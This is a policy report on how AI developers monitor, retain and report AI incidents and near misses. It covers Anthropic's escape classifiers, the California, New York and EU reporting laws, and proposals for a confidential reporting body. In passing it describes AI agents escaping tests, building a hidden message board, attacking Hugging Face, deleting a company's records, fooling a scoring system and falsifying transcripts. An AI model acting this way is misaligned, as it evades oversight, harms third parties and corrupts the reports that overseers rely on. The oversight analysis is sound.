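Anthropic promised in July to expand its monitoring, and by the end of August it had introduced a classifier for its own hacking tests. If a model tries to escape or unexpectedly gets internet access, the classifier blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person. Anthropic has put a similar classifier into its higher-risk training and now checks the stored records of most other internal work by its advanced agents. It also asks outside testers to continuously monitor the reasoning, actions and network activity of any unreleased models they use without the usual hacking safeguards.

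In September Anthropic reported that its live monitors reliably caught the behaviour seen in the incidents. Like OpenAI's replay, this shows that the monitors can detect a known problem. METR's investigation of the incidents could provide a more independent test if it also covers the new monitors.

### What it costs to keep everything

Storage is probably the smallest cost. If each of the 481 million transcripts that Anthropic searched took up one megabyte, and storage cost two cents per gigabyte a month, keeping them all would cost about $10,000 a month. Network logs and copies of old models would add to this, but a company that trains advanced AI could easily afford the total.

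Reading the transcripts costs far more. A megabyte of text is roughly 250,000 tokens, the pieces of words a model processes. At $1 per million tokens and a megabyte per transcript, having a model read all 481 million transcripts once would cost about $120 million. Anthropic used a simple scan to pick out 9.2 million for Claude to review, which would cost about $2.3 million at the same price. But nobody reads the transcripts that such a scan wrongly rejects.

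Privacy is harder to protect because transcripts of ordinary use can contain medical questions, business secrets and private messages. Even a test transcript may contain a stranger's data if the agent broke into a real system, as in the January incident. European data protection law bars organisations from keeping personal data longer than they need it, so a developer would have to justify a long retention period. It could keep full records of its own tests for years but delete customers' conversations much sooner unless a monitor had flagged them.

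The archive would also attract thieves. Records of the Hugging Face attack contain working attack methods and passwords that were usable until someone cancelled them. Removing these details would make the records safer but could destroy evidence. A developer could instead keep a sealed original and give most researchers a copy without the dangerous parts. Access to the original shouldn't be so restricted that the people who could recognise a problem never see the records, as happened when Sandia's engineers didn't get the military's accident list.

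Anyone who sues a developer may be able to demand its records. In May 2025, a federal court in New York ordered OpenAI to preserve ChatGPT conversations that it would otherwise have deleted, because newspapers suing it over copyright wanted them as evidence. OpenAI objected that the order overrode its users' privacy choices. The duty to keep new conversations ended that September, but the court later ordered the company to hand over 20 million older ones with identifying details removed.

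A developer that fears lawsuits has a reason to log less and delete sooner. Airlines had a similar worry about flight data until the FAA promised to limit the use of that data as grounds for penalties. Governments could make AI developers a similar promise about near misses that the developers find in their own records. The promise should not cover events that harmed someone, because the victims may need those records to prove what happened.

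## Who must report AI failures, and whether near misses count

An AI developer that finds a near miss in its records usually has no legal duty to tell anyone outside the company, because the main laws on reporting AI failures concern events that have already done serious harm. California and New York make a narrow exception by requiring developers to report a model that deceives them.

### What each law requires

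California's law took effect in January 2026. Under the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, companies that train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations must report any "critical safety incident". There are four kinds:

- Someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, and this leads to death or injury.
- A catastrophic risk becomes real and causes harm.
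- The developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury.
- A model uses deception to get round its developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. Tests designed to bring out this behaviour don't count.

A catastrophic risk is one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. One example is a model carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight.

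Only the deception clause covers events without harm. If a thief copied a model's weights and nobody died or was injured, the developer wouldn't have to report the theft under this law.

The developer has 15 days from discovering an incident to report it to the state's Office of Emergency Services. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must alert the police or another suitable authority within 24 hours. The fine for failing to report is up to $1 million per violation, but it applies only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million.

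New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. An earlier version tied incidents to at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion of damage, according to *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026). The final version uses California's definition instead.

From 2027, New York will require AI companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic to report incidents within 72 hours. According to Infobae's *Nueva York exigirá a OpenAI y Anthropic informar en 72 horas* (2026), the period starts when the company determines that an incident has happened or learns facts that make this reasonable to believe, so it can't delay the deadline by refusing to draw an obvious conclusion. The maximum fine is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act*. Illinois has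 a similar law that also starts in 2027 and adds independent audits.

The European Union's AI Act sets separate reporting duties for high-risk systems, under Article 73, and for the most powerful general-purpose models, under Article 55. Article 55 requires developers of these models to report serious incidents "without undue delay". A voluntary code of practice, which OpenAI and Anthropic have signed, sets deadlines for these Article 55 reports.

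| | California | New York | EU: high-risk systems | EU: most powerful general-purpose models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Critical safety incident | Same as California | Death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, or a breach of fundamental rights | Similar harms, plus serious cybersecurity breaches under the code |
| Deadline | 15 days | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | 2 to 15 days under the code, with 5 for a cybersecurity breach |
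| Recipient | Office of Emergency Services | An office in the Department of Financial Services | National regulators | The European Commission's AI Office |
| Confidentiality | Exempt from public records law | Exempt from public records law | Authorities must protect confidential information | Authorities must protect confidential information |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | Set by each country | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
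| Must developers report an event without harm? | Only some deception by a model | Only some deception by a model | No | Generally no, though a breach such as stolen weights can count before anyone is hurt |

The EU code also treats a near miss as a possible reason for a developer to reassess its safety framework, but it doesn't require a report of the near miss itself.

Secrecy limits what others can learn from the American reports. Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026) notes that New York and California both exempt the reports from their public records laws. California's office may pass reports to the legislature, the governor, the federal government and other state agencies. From 2027 it must also produce an annual summary without names. But the state's law sets out no procedure for quickly warning other developers.

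The reports may also omit the details an investigator most needs. California's form must ask for the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a short description and whether the company was using the model internally. IRMI, a publisher for the insurance industry, lists the same four items for New York. Neither list includes which safeguards failed or which remained. A developer could complete the form and still leave out the important details, as the Lion Air captain did in his maintenance log.

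### Whether OpenAI had to report what it saw

OpenAI's 2026 case is a good test of these laws because its staff noticed trouble well before its agents attacked Hugging Face. In late May, a team saw agents using the message board and reaching the internet, and on 27 June responders found agents misusing the software store during a hacking test.

California's law was in force by then. Nobody had died or been injured, and there had been no catastrophe, so only the law's deception clause could have applied, and it is doubtful that it did. The agents had broken rules by exploiting a software flaw and leaving each other notes, but that didn't necessarily deceive anyone. The clearest evidence of deception comes from July, when agents tried to fool the scoring system and falsified parts of some transcripts.

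OpenAI could also have argued that the events didn't show a materially greater catastrophic risk, since its on-call staff thought the test could continue. The exemption for tests would have helped less, because the May events happened during training and the June test was meant to measure hacking skill, not to tempt agents to deceive OpenAI.

European law probably didn't require a report either. The nearest category was a serious cybersecurity breach, but it isn't clear that misuse of a company's own software store would be serious enough. The duty also applies to models on the European market, so it may not cover models that a company is still training or using only for research.

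New York's law would have led to the same result as California's, because the definitions match. If the events had qualified, though, the deadlines would have differed. Counting from 27 June, a report to California would have been due by 12 July, the second day of the attack on Hugging Face, and a report to New York by 30 June, 11 days before the attack began.

Even the attack might not have been reportable in California without evidence of deception, because it did far less than $1 billion of damage. The same is true of the break-ins by Anthropic's models, one of which deleted a real company's records. The definition therefore leaves out some real harm as well as most near misses.

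A better rule would require a report whenever an agent reaches a system or network that its developer meant to keep it away from. It would have covered the events of May without requiring staff to decide whether the agents were being deceptive or how likely a catastrophe was. It would need a minimum level of seriousness, so that a blocked attempt to open one web page didn't count.

Companies can exploit a poorly written definition. Wei and Heim describe American states that exempted thefts of encrypted data from their reporting laws. Companies then didn't report thefts in which the intruder had also taken the key. Complaints about data breaches fell by 13.1% in states that closed this loophole.

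*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) had advised lawmakers to make sure that reporting thresholds could change with the technology. SB 53 requires a state department to review some of the law's definitions every year, including "frontier model" and "large frontier developer", but not "critical safety incident", which determines whether a near miss counts.

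A state might still learn of a near miss indirectly. Large developers must send California summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from using their models internally, normally every three months, and National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act* describes a similar duty in New York. But a company could summarise its view of the risk without describing the events that informed it.

### What public databases can see

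The AI Incident Database, an independent public collection, accepts submissions from anyone. It covers any alleged "harm or near harm event" involving AI, so near misses qualify. The OECD's AI Incidents Monitor finds events by tracking reputable news outlets and uses a definition that requires actual harm. The AIAAIC Repository includes events that could have caused harm, but only once they are public.

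These collections can't include an internal near miss until somebody reveals it. Anthropic's model broke into another organisation's computer in January 2026, but the company didn't disclose this until September. The AI Incident Database would have accepted the case in January if anyone had known to submit it. Because the collections rely on the press, they probably also favour events with visible victims, which near misses usually lack.

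Wei and Heim found that these databases lack support from industry and government, and that most of the top contributors to the AI Incident Database come from civil society. By contrast, an American directory of dam incidents combines records from federal programmes, engineers, professional organisations and private collections. The people who run and inspect dams help supply the data, so incidents can be recorded without first appearing in the news.

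Users can fill some of the gaps if they know where to report. In a European Commission survey, 81% of consumers who had a problem with a product told the retailer or service provider, 26% told the manufacturer and 10% told a government agency. The company behind an AI app may therefore hear about a failure long before the model's developer or a regulator does. User reports also matter because automated monitoring is incomplete. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of cloud services for generative AI in which people, not automated monitors, reported 38.3% of incidents.

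A longer list wouldn't necessarily give a reliable count. Sidhu and colleagues ask whether a recurring failure should count once or many times. About 700 agents joined the attack on Hugging Face, so a database could record one incident or hundreds. One entry for each failed safeguard, with the number of agents noted, would be more useful for learning.

### Seven choices for a reporting system

Wei and Heim set out seven choices that the designers of a reporting system must make. They compared systems in nuclear power, aviation, pesticides, pharmaceuticals, cybersecurity, dams, rail, workplace safety and healthcare.

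| Choice | Options | What the comparison suggests for near misses |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | Learning or accountability | Separate systems may be necessary, because the threat of fines discourages reports |
| Who reports, and to whom | Users, victims, outsiders, companies, staff, governments | Several groups may each know part of what happened, and staff may trust a body that isn't the regulator |
| Type of incident | Safety, rights or security | Details of security flaws need more careful handling |
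| How far the danger got | Hazard, situation, near miss or harm event | Near misses and harm events can go through the same system |
| Enforcement | Voluntary or mandatory | Near-miss reporting is usually voluntary |
| Anonymity | Open, confidential or anonymous | People who fear blame need protection, but anonymous reports are harder to follow up |
| What happens afterwards | Sharing, public disclosure, audit or regulatory action | A report is useful only if someone analyses it and passes on the lesson |

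In most of the nine industries, companies must report serious harm, but reporting near misses is voluntary. The same approach may be a mistake for AI. A pilot can write down what happened on a flight, but only the developer has the transcripts, permissions and alerts needed to understand what an agent did. If developers can choose which near misses to report, they may leave out the most embarrassing ones.

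Near misses could provide far more evidence than harmful events alone. In one hospital study cited by Wei and Heim, 82% of reported safety incidents caused no harm and less than 1% caused major harm. They also cite an estimate that near misses are up to 300 times as common as harmful events. Nobody knows whether the ratio is similar for AI.

Wei and Heim's comparison covers mostly American reporting systems and doesn't weigh the benefits of reporting against its costs. It is better evidence about how to design a reporting system than about how many AI accidents such a system would prevent.

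### The case for a confidential body

AI could have a reporting body like NASA's, which takes confidential reports from pilots but can't punish them. In 2023, Kris Shrishak recommended a voluntary, confidential system with a simple form and limited immunity from fines, in one of the early proposals for AI incident reporting collected by Stein-Perlman, Lodemann and colleagues. A trusted third party would run the system and, like NASA, give people proof that they filed a report.

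If someone at OpenAI had told such a body about the message board in May, an analyst could have called to ask what else the agents could reach, then warned other developers that agents in a sealed test might communicate through shared software. When the same store caused an alert in June, the analyst would have had a reason to call back.

The body could also have warned the other developers that used Irregular's faulty hacking tests, but only if one of them had noticed the problem. Developers would therefore still have to search their records.

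The economic argument is that companies will share less than would be best for everyone, because a company that admits a near miss risks bad publicity while most of the benefit goes to others. To change this, someone would have to make sharing less risky or require it. Experts seem to support more sharing. In a 2023 survey quoted by Stein-Perlman and colleagues, 49 of 51 respondents at least somewhat agreed that leading developers should report accidents and near misses to suitable government bodies and to each other, although agreeing did not commit anyone to reporting.

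### Whether aviation's model would work for AI

Copying NASA's aviation reporting system doesn't guarantee that people will use the new one. NASA also runs a confidential system for American railways, but only 23 of about 800 railway companies joined, and some left because they thought it didn't work. The incentives would also differ in AI. A pilot who reports a mistake may avoid a licence suspension, but an AI engineer has no licence to protect and is more likely to worry about losing their job.

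Governments could deal with low participation by requiring every large developer to take part while letting each employee decide whether to report. Each developer would have to tell staff about the system, let them report without a manager's approval, and answer the analysts' questions.

There are so few AI developers that readers could often guess which company an anonymised report came from. An account of a thousand agents building a message board would have pointed to OpenAI as soon as the attack became public. The alert to other developers could list only what they should check, such as whether agents can write to a shared store. A full account could come out later, perhaps alongside similar cases from other companies.

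Hiding the employee's identity from the company is harder, because only a few people may have seen the alert. Employees who report therefore need protection even if their employer works out who they are. California already bars frontier developers from punishing certain staff for some disclosures. If an employee shows that a disclosure contributed to a punishment, the company must prove that it would have imposed the punishment anyway. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and send monthly updates to anyone who uses it. These updates could help with a problem seen in hospitals, where a lack of feedback discourages staff from reporting.

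These protections don't fit near misses well. They cover staff whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents, and only if those staff reasonably believe that a catastrophic risk poses a specific and substantial danger or that the company has broken the law. Someone who has seen an odd event and isn't sure what it means may not qualify. Outside the company, the protections cover reports to the attorney general and federal authorities, which would include a new federal reporting body but might not include a private one. Other California whistleblower laws still apply, but lawmakers should explicitly protect near-miss reports.

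Developers have commercial reasons to resist reporting near misses. Wei and Heim doubt that developers would share willingly, given their reluctance to reveal details of their models and training data. Airlines also compete, but many pool flight data through a company that removes identifying details. An AI near miss often involves a weak sandbox or a missed alert, which a developer can describe without revealing how it trains its models. This would be harder in some cases. For example, OpenAI thinks training rewarded its agents for sharing information, and explaining this fully could reveal valuable methods. An analyst bound by a confidentiality agreement could see the details and pass on only the warning.

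Lawyers may advise a company against reporting if a court could later order it to hand over the report. Wei and Heim cite a survey in which 72% of physicians said they would be more likely to report if the law kept their reports out of lawsuits. Lawmakers could give this protection to reports of events that harmed nobody while leaving the original logs available to courts, much as the FAA can still act on a pilot's mistake if it learns of it from another source.

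Some reports would contain working attack methods. The body could share these details immediately with security teams that need to fix the same flaw, and publish them after the repair. It should set a publication date in advance, because records tend to stay secret when nobody has to justify withholding them. California's law has a related weakness, because it requires the state to limit access to reports on the internal use of models to officials with "a specific need to know the information". This compartmentation has the same drawback as it does in the nuclear forces.

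Too many trivial reports would be a practical problem, but probably not a decisive one. NASA already sorts through thousands of reports a month and issues alerts on very few. AI monitors could produce far more, so the body shouldn't accept every automatic flag. It could ask for reports of events in which an accident was credible and few safeguards remained, and combine reports with the same cause.

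The hardest problem is that a company can describe its own near miss too favourably, as Anthropic did at first. Independent investigators with a legal right to see the records could check the company's account. The National Transportation Safety Board is a good model because it investigates accidents but can't fine anyone. METR and Redwood Research did similar work at OpenAI, but only by invitation. Investigators with a right of access would have less reason to worry about being invited back.

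The case for a confidential reporting body is strong, but a purely voluntary one would probably fail, as the railway system did. It would work better if developers also had to report a few specified kinds of near miss, such as an agent escaping its sandbox or disabling its monitoring.

### What existed by late 2026

Governments have made more progress on reporting disasters. New York's new Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust (DIGIT) will receive reports under the RAISE Act. Spangler (2026) reported on the office's first full-time hire in September, in *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*. The office opened its online portal for developers on 10 November, and members of the public will also be able to report suspected incidents. A new research centre at Binghamton University will help the office review companies' safety frameworks.

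On 17 November, New York's attorney general announced a unit to enforce AI laws. Crowell & Moring's *New York Attorney General Establishes First-of-its-Kind AI Enforcement Unit* (2026) notes that her office has encouraged AI workers to submit whistleblower complaints. This gives workers a way to expose wrongdoing, but they may hesitate to report a colleague's honest mistake to an enforcement unit.

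In 2025 the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group that includes OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, announced that its members had agreed to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities. The agreement could help developers warn each other, but it doesn't give individual employees a confidential place to report.

Sidhu and colleagues wrote in July 2026 that AI had no widely adopted system for tracking near misses. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) assessed 24 countries using public information up to the end of August. Fewer than 30% of those countries had relatively stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing near misses.

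DIGIT could add a voluntary channel for near misses without waiting for a new institution to be set up. But it is part of a state regulator and oversees the companies whose staff would be reporting, so they might be as wary of it as pilots were of the FAA's own reporting programme in 1975.
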